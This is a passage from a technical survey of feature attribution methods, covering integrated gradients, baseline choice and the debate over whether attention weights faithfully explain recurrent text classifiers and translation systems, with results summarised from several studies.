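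Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output close to zero. A near-zero output isn't enough on its own. If someone altered a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, using that image as the baseline would produce attributions that partly reflect the alterations. For text, they chose the all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word, because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that a zero embedding functions as a missing word in the network.

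The best defence of baselines is that any claim about why something happened compares it with an alternative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of explanation methods for climate and weather models, points out that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes the question explicit. Attention weights don't need a baseline, so it is unclear what comparison they describe.

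Researchers who can't settle on one baseline can average over many. Expected gradients does this with examples from the training data, which takes a lot of computation. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) needs less because it draws its baselines from the interpolation path itself. This gives more weight to gradients near the real input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and an average of its outputs along the path, which is harder to interpret than the difference from its output for a blank input.

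A more thorough solution is to train the network to recognise missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learns by filling in masked words. Its mask embedding therefore represents "no information at this position", and the researchers use it as the baseline when they attribute an output to input tokens. Most language models don't have this option because they are trained only to predict the next token, without masks.

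### Artificial inputs along the interpolation path

Even with a good baseline, the points between it and the real input can be unrealistic. The vector halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "excellent" belongs to no word and never appeared in training, yet the gradient there counts as much as the gradient at the real sentence. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) avoids such points by scoring the tokens in a language model's input from gradients at the real input alone, but this brings back the problem of saturation.

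Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolate the problem in a function of two inputs. They move a bump in the output around a circle and record the attribution at one fixed point. The bump is always far from that point, yet the integrated gradients scores change substantially whenever it crosses the straight line from the baseline to the point. Their own method, Reveal-IG, replaces the line of single inputs with a series of probability distributions that start broad and narrow around the real input. It attributes the change in the network's average output as the distributions narrow. The bump still affects the scores, but less. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two kinds of network, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure they report. They also tested it on tabular data, but not on text.

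Many other variants change the interpolation path. Zhuo and Ge (2024) argue in *IG²* that noise builds up where the output is saturated, and they construct a path that moves the network's internal representation towards that of an example from another class. *FRInGe* (2026), whose own method works with distributions, lists several more. One changes the inputs with the smallest gradients first, another gradually sharpens a blurred image, and a third uses a generative model to stay close to realistic data.

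*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) takes the shortest path under a distance measure that depends on the network. It proves that the absolute values of the scores then add up to the absolute change in output, which prevents large positive and negative scores from cancelling out. But the equality can hold only if all nonzero scores have the same sign, so token 1 couldn't get a positive score while token 2 got a negative one. That is an odd property to want for attention, where some tokens matter mainly because they draw weight away from others.

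*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) raises the related objection that every score is zero if the whole interpolation path lies in a region where the output is flat. This is true, but the output at the real input then equals the output at the baseline, so there is no difference to explain. The example is better evidence for choosing baselines carefully than for a flaw in the averaging.

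Ablation also creates unnatural inputs, but an attention heatmap avoids the problem entirely because it comes from a single run on the real sentence.

### Fading gradients in recurrent networks

The chain rule counts every route, but in a recurrent network the routes from early inputs may add almost nothing to the gradient. Ismail and colleagues show that the gradient for an early input is a product with one factor for each later step. If the recurrent weights are small enough, the parts of each factor that contain them shrink toward zero, and what remains depends mostly on the forget gates.

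They tested this on artificial data with 100 time steps of random noise. In one set, the only useful signal lay between steps 30 and 70. An LSTM classified 98.6% of these examples correctly, so it must have used the signal. Yet the overlap between its gradient map and the important region was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was also 0.000 when the signal came in the first 30 steps, but that proves little. The LSTM classified only 53.4% of those examples correctly, so it had hardly learned the task, and a low overlap is correct when a network has forgotten the signal.

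Ismail and colleagues found a similar result with brain scans. They trained an LSTM to recognise which task a person was doing from a scan that ended with a rest period. More than 70% of the features with the largest gradients came from the rest period, which contains no useful information. Removing the 10% of features with the largest gradients lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the 10% picked out by the gradients of a modified LSTM, with attention over its inputs, lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the ordinary LSTM was using features that its own gradients did not pick out.

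These experiments used plain gradients, which Ismail and colleagues took to represent more complex gradient methods. Integrated gradients should do somewhat better, since its scores can't all fade to zero when the output has changed. But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so late steps could still get credit that belongs to early ones.

The networks that Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind also have attention, which reduces the fading problem. Adding an attention layer over the hidden states gave an overlap of 0.048 for early signals and 0.045 for late ones, with 100% accuracy on both. Both scores are low (the modified LSTM reached 0.124 at best in the same comparison), but there is no bias towards the end of the sequence. Attention gives early inputs a short route to the output, and gradients fade less over short routes than long ones. The problem is therefore most serious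 for recurrent networks without attention, which have no attention weights to use instead.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise the most general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider tests that use a feature's score to infer how the network behaves near the real input, such as whether raising the feature would raise the output. They prove that no such test can be guaranteed to beat random guessing when the score comes from any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

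The function $f$ shows why. With only one input, completeness forces its score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, so at $x = 2$ the score is 1. Any other function that starts at 0 and reaches 1 at $x = 2$ also gets a score of 1, even if it is rising steeply or falling there. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs by leaving the network's behaviour near the real input unchanged and altering it further away until the score takes any value they like. The proof requires a baseline outside the unchanged region and a class of networks flexible enough to allow such changes, as ordinary neural networks are.

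This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem is wider. First, for simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, a complete and linear method gets the direction of the slope wrong between 25% and 50% of the time under fairly ordinary conditions. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether a feature mattered locally at all. Integrated gradients, with 20 steps and either of two baselines, was close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets.

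In a small enough neighbourhood, plain gradients always detect whether a feature matters, because that is what they measure. Integrated gradients also takes in how $f$ behaves far from the real input, which lets it detect a feature's effect despite the flat stretch of $f$ but makes it unreliable here.

This result matters less for the question people usually use heatmaps to answer. Someone who asks whether the word "not" affected a prediction wants to compare the sentence with one that lacks the word, not to learn the effect of a small change to its embedding. Integrated gradients does compare the word's presence with its absence, though the switching token shows that it can get the size of the effect wrong. The theorem does not apply to attention weights, because they are neither complete nor linear, but they are not guaranteed to beat guessing either.

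Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the network as often as needed to answer it. They estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a network responds to small changes in any of ten features. Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, takes only 31 runs for a 30-word sentence, including the run on the original. That is often fewer than integrated gradients requires.

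### Total influence without the route

Integrated gradients can't show which route carried the influence, because it gives identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance. The two-token network with recurrence computes $y = 0.82\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$. A network with no recurrence or attention could compute the same formula directly and would get the same scores, even though 0.72 of token 1's 0.82 passes through a neighbouring state in the recurrent network and the other network has no such state.

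Integrated gradients is therefore an awkward way to support the 2017 objection. It includes the effects of the memory cell and the recurrent state, but it can't measure how much influence passed through either one. If its results disagree with an attention heatmap, the cause could be the recurrence, but it could equally be the size of the vectors, a route through the weights or a poor baseline.

Finding the route requires looking inside the network. Lundstrom and colleagues describe an earlier method, conductance, that accumulates only the gradient flowing through a chosen neuron along the interpolation path. Applied to the second hidden state in the two-token network, it would recover the 0.72. They also propose a method for finding which neurons are responsible for a particular region of an attribution map. Such methods cannot be implementation-invariant, because two equivalent networks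 may have quite different neurons.

Another option is to treat an attention weight as the output to explain. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this with an interpolation path that starts with every attention score at zero, where all positions share the weight equally, and ends at the real scores. If $p_s$ is the weight at position $s$ and $z_j$ is the score at position $j$, the softmax gives

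$$\frac{\partial p_s}{\partial z_j} = p_s\,(\mathbf{1}_{j=s} - p_j)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=s}$ is 1 if $j = s$ and 0 otherwise. Raising the score at any other position therefore lowers the weight at $s$. In the switching example, token 1's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 along this interpolation path, and the whole fall of 0.4 goes to token 2's score.

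## Integrated gradients applied to recurrent systems, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups used integrated gradients to identify the words a trained network relied on, then changed those words to see whether the output changed. Few of them tested attention the same way, so their results support integrated gradients more than they support the case against attention.

### Questions about images and tables

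*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta et al., 2018) examined three question-answering systems. Two of the four researchers, Taly and Sundararajan, had also worked on the 2017 paper on integrated gradients.

One of the systems answers questions about photographs. A multi-layer LSTM processes the question, its states attend to features of the image, and the network picks one of the 3,000 most common answers in its training data. A heatmap of the attention weights could show which parts of the photograph the attention layer read from, but not which words of the question mattered, because the words reach the answer through the LSTM.

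Mudrakarta and colleagues used the same photograph with an empty question as the baseline. They excluded cases where the network gave the same answer to the empty question, because there was no change to explain. For one photograph, the network correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. The network still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast the bricks were speaking.

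Across the dataset, the highest attributions often went to words like "how", "what" and "there", while many nouns got very little. To measure how much the network depended on such words, Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted all words from the questions except those that most often had the highest attribution. With only "color" left, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1%, but it kept 44.3% of that accuracy with no question at all, by guessing from the photograph. The researchers suspect that the generic words determine the type of answer and that the image mostly determines the answer itself. They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually got a low attribution, such as "mornings" or "copyrights". The network still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

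They also built empty phrases from high-attribution words and put them in front of the questions. As a control, they did the same with phrases made of low-attribution words.

| Phrase before the question | Attributions of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7% |
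| All three phrases above combined | High | 19% |
| "answer this" | Low | 55.7% |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3% |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8% |
| All three control phrases combined | Low | 46.9% |

The combined rows count a question as wrong if any of the three phrases led to a wrong answer. The harmful phrases are longer on average, which might explain part of the gap. But "in not many words" did far more damage than "answer this for me", even though both have four words.

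The second system, Neural Programmer, answers questions about Wikipedia tables by turning each question into a short program of four operations. For the question of which nation earned the most gold medals, it chose an operation that takes the first row of the table, and the word "gold" contributed most to this choice. The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order. Rearranging the table rows in the test set reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 23%.

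Attributions also showed which words triggered the wrong operations. Four phrases containing such words, including "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", together cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", together cut it only to 27.1%. Four phrases gave each question more chances to fail than two did, but the mildest harmful phrase alone still lowered accuracy to 23.5%, compared with 29.5% for the worst control.

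Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote all these phrases by hand, so they could have picked ones that worked especially well. This is less of a concern in their experiment on a third system, which reads a passage of text and has no recurrence, because other researchers had already designed the attacks without using attributions. Each attack tries to mislead the system by adding a sentence to the passage. Attributions helped predict the outcome of 1,000 such attacks, which failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

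Together, these tests are good evidence that the attributions reflected something real about the networks. They aren't evidence that attention would have done worse, because Mudrakarta and colleagues didn't test attention. They couldn't have tested it on the image system, which had no attention map over the question.

### Essay scoring

Parekh and colleagues discussed attention only to reject it, because it covers just one route from input to output, as the 2017 paper had argued. They then used integrated gradients to study two networks that grade school essays. SkipFlow reads an essay with an LSTM and uses the LSTM's intermediate states to judge coherence. The other, a memory-augmented neural network (MANN), stores sample essays for each grade and uses them to score new ones.

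The researchers deleted words from each essay, starting with those with the lowest attributions. On average, SkipFlow needed about 31% of the words to stay within one point of its original score, and MANN needed about 51%. When they instead started from an empty essay and added the words with the highest attributions first, the figures were 45% and 52%. The resulting texts are unreadable but can still score well. SkipFlow gave one jumble of the top 40% of an essay's words 21 out of 30, after giving the full essay 20. MANN gave 18 to both the full essay and its own version of the jumble.

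Scoring "within one point" is more impressive on a longer scale. Parekh and colleagues report their detailed results for an essay question with a 30-point scale, where one point is very little. Scores on two of the other questions run only from 0 to 3.

Deleting the 20% of words with the lowest attributions changed MANN's scores by less than 1%, whereas earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that deleting about as many words at random lowered them by 20%. The ranking therefore separates words that matter to the network from words that don't, though an attention-based ranking might have done so too.

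SkipFlow's attributions were concentrated in roughly the first 30% of each essay. Fading gradients are an unlikely explanation, because they would have favored the end of the essay. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed SkipFlow's scores by 10% and MANN's by only 2%, as one would expect if SkipFlow depends mainly on the beginning.

The group extended this work in *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), and Kumar, Parekh and colleagues (2023) published the journal version, *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*. In the 2021 paper, the group added a scorer based on BERT, a pretrained language model, and found that word order had little effect on its scores either. Two expert raters agreed that essays with shuffled sentences should lose marks.

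The group also searched for short strings of words that change the score of almost any essay. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's scores on one question by half the scale on average. Integrated gradients gave such trigger words about three times the attribution of ordinary words. A small LSTM given only the attributions detected whether an essay contained triggers with 94.3% accuracy. The search for triggers used gradients, so it may have favored words that a gradient-based method would flag. Still, the triggers did change the scores, so the high attributions were justified.

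By 2021, the group had dropped the argument about routes and objected instead that using attention would require changing the models under test. This objection makes sense for a scorer with no attention layer over the essay's words, but BERT consists largely of such layers, so the group could have compared its attention weights with the attributions directly.

*A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* removes words from a passage in order of their integrated gradients scores until a reading system changes its answer. Two recurrent systems changed their answers after losing an average of 16% and 22% of the passage. But the highest-scoring words often included the answer itself, and a system that has to copy its answer from the passage can hardly succeed once the answer is gone. The study doesn't repeat the test by removing words in order of attention weight.

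### Word alignment in translation

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with gradients directly. They asked which source word contributed most to each word of a translation, and checked the answers against alignments marked by people.

They also argued against attention on grounds that don't depend on routes. In the systems they studied, the network computes its attention weights before it selects the next word. Suppose the next English word could be either "old" or "man", which correspond to different words in the German sentence. The weights are the same whichever word the network outputs, so they can't explain both choices. A gradient can, because it is computed from the probability of one particular word.

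The basic method multiplies each source word's gradient by its embedding. A refined version uses SmoothGrad, which averages the results over 30 copies of the embeddings, each with random noise added. These copies lie around the real input, whereas integrated gradients uses points along a line from a baseline to the input, so the study tests only a related method.

For German-to-English translation, the alignment error rates were as follows (0% would be perfect agreement with the human alignments):

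| Method | LSTM with attention | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 42.8% | 38.5% | 53.4% |
| Gradient times embedding | 47.5% | 33.1% | 77.7% |
| Gradient times embedding, with SmoothGrad | 31.4% | 27.3% | 36.4% |

A transformer is a network built mainly from attention layers, with no recurrence. A convolutional network combines neighbouring words through fixed-size windows.

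Averaging over noisy inputs doesn't help by itself. When the researchers averaged the LSTM's attention weights this way, the error rate rose from 42.8% to 47.3%. In all six translation directions they tried, the LSTM's attention weights gave better alignments than plain gradients but worse ones than SmoothGrad.

A plain gradient includes every route from input to output, yet it aligned words less accurately than attention did. Averaging the gradients made them more accurate than attention, which suggests that missing routes are not the main problem with attention.

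All these figures were measured by forcing each system to produce a human translation, including words it might never have chosen. The researchers also let the systems translate freely and compared the results with alignments from an automatic tool. For the LSTM, the error rate was 33.6% with attention and 20.5% with SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad's advantage did not depend on the forced translations.

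A low error rate still doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A network may benefit from using words other than the aligned one, and a method that correctly showed this would have a higher error rate. Alignment therefore measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness. Ding, Xu and Koehn advise against using it as a benchmark for such methods because alignments are ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

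### The same test for both methods

He, Tu and colleagues came closer to a fair test of faithfulness in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019). They ranked the words of each source sentence by integrated gradients and by attention, replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked words with zeros, and measured how much the translation's BLEU score fell. A larger fall indicates a better ranking.

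One of their Chinese-to-English systems followed the recurrent design of Bahdanau and colleagues, the kind of network the 2017 objection was about. Removing the words picked by attention damaged its translations more than removing random words, so attention did identify influential words, but removing those picked by integrated gradients did more damage still. Removing five words picked by integrated gradients cut the BLEU score by 64%.

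Setting embeddings to zero suits integrated gradients, which also measures influence relative to a zero embedding. On a transformer, He and colleagues also tried deleting the words and, separately, replacing them with others of the same part of speech. Integrated gradients still did better, by roughly one BLEU point. For the recurrent system, they report only the test with zeros.

They also ranked words by how much the BLEU score fell when they removed each one on its own. This ranking beat integrated gradients when they removed a single word, which is unsurprising because the ranking comes from the same test. It did worse when they removed two or more words, so the effects of single removals may be a poor guide to the effects of joint ones.

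Finally, He and colleagues looked for source words that the transformer had failed to translate properly. Human annotators had marked 553 of these in 500 sentences. A faithful method should give these words low scores, because they contributed little to the output. When the researchers flagged the 5% of words with the lowest scores, integrated gradients had an F1 score of 0.248 and attention 0.058. F1 combines missed words and false alarms into one measure, where 1 is perfect. Neither method is accurate enough to rely on, but the gap is consistent with the 2017 example in which attention correctly highlighted the Chinese word for "house" while the translation left it out.

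A more recent study of transformers is more favorable to attention. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) fed attribution maps from a trained translation system into the attention layers of a new one to test which maps helped most. Attention maps from Marian-MT improved the translations more than integrated gradients maps did, but those from mBART, a larger system, were less useful and sometimes made German-to-English translations worse. Since the new system used the maps as attention scores, the test probably favors maps that already resemble attention. The study also reduced each word's integrated gradients scores to the length of a vector, which discards the sign. This may have put the method at a disadvantage, because Ding, Xu and Koehn had found that the sign helps show which source words count towards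 a translation and which count against it.

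## The 2019 dispute over recurrent text classifiers

Much of the 2019 argument over attention concerned recurrent classifiers, which read a text and assign it a label and are simpler than translation systems. In these classifiers, the text can affect the label only through the attention layer. A misleading heatmap must therefore result from mixing of information between tokens, tokens that change the attention weights, or something about the attention layer itself.

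Jain and Wallace expected that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. The 2017 objection gives a reason to doubt the first expectation, because a word can affect the prediction through its neighbours' vectors. The second expectation raises the separate question of whether an explanation has to be unique.

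### Agreement with and without recurrence

Jain and Wallace's main network passes word embeddings through a bidirectional LSTM, applies one attention layer and sends the weighted sum to a final layer. They trained it on seven two-way classification tasks, on judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and on answering questions about CNN articles and short artificial stories (bAbI). The two-way classification texts range from film-review sentences averaging 19 words, in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words.

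They also trained a version with an averaging encoder in place of the LSTM. This encoder transforms each word's embedding separately, so the vector at "good" contains information only about "good". This closes the route through neighbouring positions but leaves open the direct route and the route through the weights.

To compare attention with another measure, they ranked the words of each text both ways and computed Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The gradient measure was the size of each word's gradient times its embedding, ignoring the sign. The averages were as follows, with ranges where they differ by predicted label:

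| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
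| CNN (questions) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI task 2 (questions) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

On SST, a τ of 0.40 means that attention and gradients rank 70% of word pairs in the same order. With the averaging encoder, they agree on about 85%. The difference is larger on the second bAbI task, where τ rises from 0.17 to 0.84.

This is what one would expect if mixing causes much of the disagreement, and Jain and Wallace suggested the same explanation.

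The high agreement on bAbI may come from a network that can barely do the task. The LSTM answered only 48% of the questions correctly, and Jain and Wallace report that averaging encoders did markedly worse than LSTMs at question answering. SST is a fairer comparison because the two encoders classified about equally well. But the two networks were still trained separately, so their attention layers may also have learned different things.

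### The effect of freezing the weights

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, because they wanted to know how the output would change if a word changed slightly but the attention stayed as shown in the heatmap. Their gradients therefore also leave out part of a word's influence, namely its effect on the output through the attention weights.

It also makes some agreement inevitable in the averaging network. Let $z$ be the network's score before the final layer turns it into a probability, $\alpha_j$ the weight at position $j$, and $v_j$ what the vector there would add to $z$ at full weight. With the weights frozen, the gradient for token $t$ is

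$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_j \alpha_j \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_t} \ \text{(LSTM)}, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial x_t} \ \text{(averaging)}.$$

With averaging, the gradient is the attention weight times a factor that depends on the token. If that factor were the same for every word, τ would be 1 whatever the network had learned. In the two-token network used earlier, switching off the recurrence leaves gradients of 0.1 and 0.9, which equal the attention weights. So part of the 0.69 on SST comes from this arithmetic and is not independent evidence that the weights indicate which words are important.

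Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, because it deletes a word and runs the whole network again, including the attention layer. The averaging encoder's attention still agreed with leave-one-out more than the LSTM's did, with an average τ about 0.375 higher.

The weight also plays a large part in this measure. In the averaging network, deleting token $t$ changes the score by

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(\bar v - v_t)$$

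where $\bar v = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ is the score before the deletion. A heavily weighted word therefore has a large effect unless its vector adds about as much as the average does. But here the agreement reflects how the network really behaves when it loses a word. No such formula holds for the LSTM, where deleting a word also changes the vectors at other positions and hence their weights.

### Whether rank correlation is a fair test

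A low τ might mean only that both rankings order the unimportant words roughly at random. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Except on SNLI, those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention in the LSTM, by 0.2 or more on average.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the test with newer attribution methods. For a bidirectional LSTM, τ between attention and integrated gradients was 0.22 on IMDb and 0.11 on SST. Integrated gradients agreed much better with DeepLIFT, at 0.73 and 0.87. On SNLI, integrated gradients agreed about as little with DeepLIFT (0.25) as with attention (0.26), so anyone who rejects attention there because of a low τ would have to reject DeepLIFT too.

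Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. They show that two methods can highlight roughly the same words and still have a τ near zero, because τ counts every pair of words equally. They suggest asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition, but that would measure plausibility. Their criticism applies less to the comparison between encoders, since noise among unimportant words should lower τ for both.

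### Different weights, same prediction

To test their second expectation, Jain and Wallace held each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even when a single word had received most of the weight. For one negative film review, in which the attention heatmap highlighted the word "waste", the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

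Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be mainly responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to present either heatmap as the reason for it.

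Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception. A few words in a discharge summary are probably strong evidence for the disease, and moving attention weight away from them did change the prediction.

Alternative weights are easy to find because a two-way classifier reduces the whole text to one number. Suppose three positions would add 2, 2 and −1 to the score at full weight. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Finding alternatives is even easier if an LSTM spreads the same evidence over every position, because the hidden states become similar and almost any weights will give the same sum. Bastings and Filippova mention later work that found such similarity in LSTMs and changed the training to reduce it.

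The three-position example also shows what is wrong with the uniqueness argument. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, most of the score came from the first position, and the fact that other weights would have given the same score doesn't change that. Jain and Wallace partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that a text may contain several sufficient reasons for a prediction, and that the attention layer itself might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

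### Erasing inputs to the attention layer

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with the importance of words. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, a separate study also from 2019, Serrano and Smith used an easier test. They checked whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. To do this, they set some of the weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, leaving the hidden states unchanged.

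They trained 24 networks on reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Each dataset had five or ten possible labels. Half the networks had one attention layer over all the words, and half used Yang and colleagues' hierarchical design, in which the final attention layer covers sentences. In each group, a third had recurrent encoders, a third had convolutional encoders that combined only nearby positions, and a third had no encoder.

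Erasing the position with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two positions had nearly equal weights. So a large weight carries some information about importance. But in the hierarchical recurrent networks, at least 84% of documents in each dataset kept their label after either erasure, even though these networks typically attended to ten or fewer sentences.

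Serrano and Smith then erased positions one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted label changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a gradient ranking, which orders positions by how fast the output changes with their attention weights. In 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking in more than half the test cases. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

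One likely reason is that attention weights have no sign. Suppose the predicted label's score is the weighted sum of three positions' values, which are 3, −2 and 1, with attention weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The score is 0.3, and the label changes if it falls below zero. Erasing a position rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Attention ranks the second position highest, but erasing it raises the score to 2.6 because that position was evidence against the label. The gradient ranking puts the first position highest, and erasing it lowers the score to −1.5, which changes the label.

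Attention weights can be wrong even about which hidden states mattered, so this failure doesn't depend on mixing below the attention layer. But mixing affects how badly attention fails. With recurrent encoders over words, the label often stayed the same until a very large share of the positions had been removed. It changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, and sooner still with no encoder, where attention generally did as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many positions. Leaving out the encoder lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points.

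Attention was also better at finding a single decisive position than its overall record suggests. In 14 of the 24 networks, erasing the position with the highest attention weight changed the label more often than erasing the position ranked first by gradients. The gradient ranking's advantage came from cases that needed several erasures. A ranking that multiplied the gradient by the attention weight beat attention on single erasures in every network, so the weights seem to contain useful information but don't convey it well on their own.

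These results cover only text classification and the final attention layer. Serrano and Smith point out that erasing attention weights until the output changes would be too crude a test for translation, where almost any erasure might change a word.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but had two objections to the experiments with alternative weights.

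One objection is that attention weights aren't independent of the rest of the network. Training adjusted the attention layer together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace replaced its weights with ones chosen separately for each text, so they didn't show that any trained network would produce those weights. Bastings and Filippova report a stricter version of this objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while everything else stays the same, and consider this impossible for attention in a deep network.

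The other reason is that people offer a heatmap as one explanation, not the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the network combines their vectors into a single number, so there are bound to be many ways to reach the same result. A second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the adversarial weights fall on another occurrence of the right word. One passage reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. A heatmap that highlights either "garden" points to the right answer.

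How far this objection goes depends on what an explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, there can be many good ones, and the right test is to ask people. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand for uniqueness makes sense if an explanation should reveal how the network gets from input to output. For that purpose they proposed four tests, which they ran on six of the classification datasets. The results for the four datasets they kept throughout are below, as F1 scores:

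| Network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-level model with uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level model with its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-level model with the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
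| Adversarially trained LSTM | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-level model with the adversarial LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM with every position weighted equally. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets, and they dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On IMDb the score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879. The test shows whether a network needs learned attention weights to do the task, but a network trained with them may still rely on them even if another network can do without them.

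Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight LSTMs that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the attention weights were similar across the networks. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, so the very different adversarial weights for these patients are less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter took the LSTM's attention weights and used them in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes dataset, this model scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.699 with weights it learned itself. This suggests that the LSTM's weights tend to fall on informative words. If recurrence had moved most of the evidence to other positions, the weights would have been poor guides for a model that can't use neighbouring words. Recurrence may have had that effect in the German-to-English system whose weights appeared to be off by one.

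However, the LSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so they may carry information about its prediction. If it gives more weight to favourable words in reviews it classifies as positive, the word-level model can use this pattern even though it has no access to the context. The test shows that the weights are useful, but not necessarily that they faithfully explain the LSTM.

**Training an adversary.** Instead of choosing new weights for each text, they trained an entire new LSTM to match the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. Its training minimised

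$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in weights}$$

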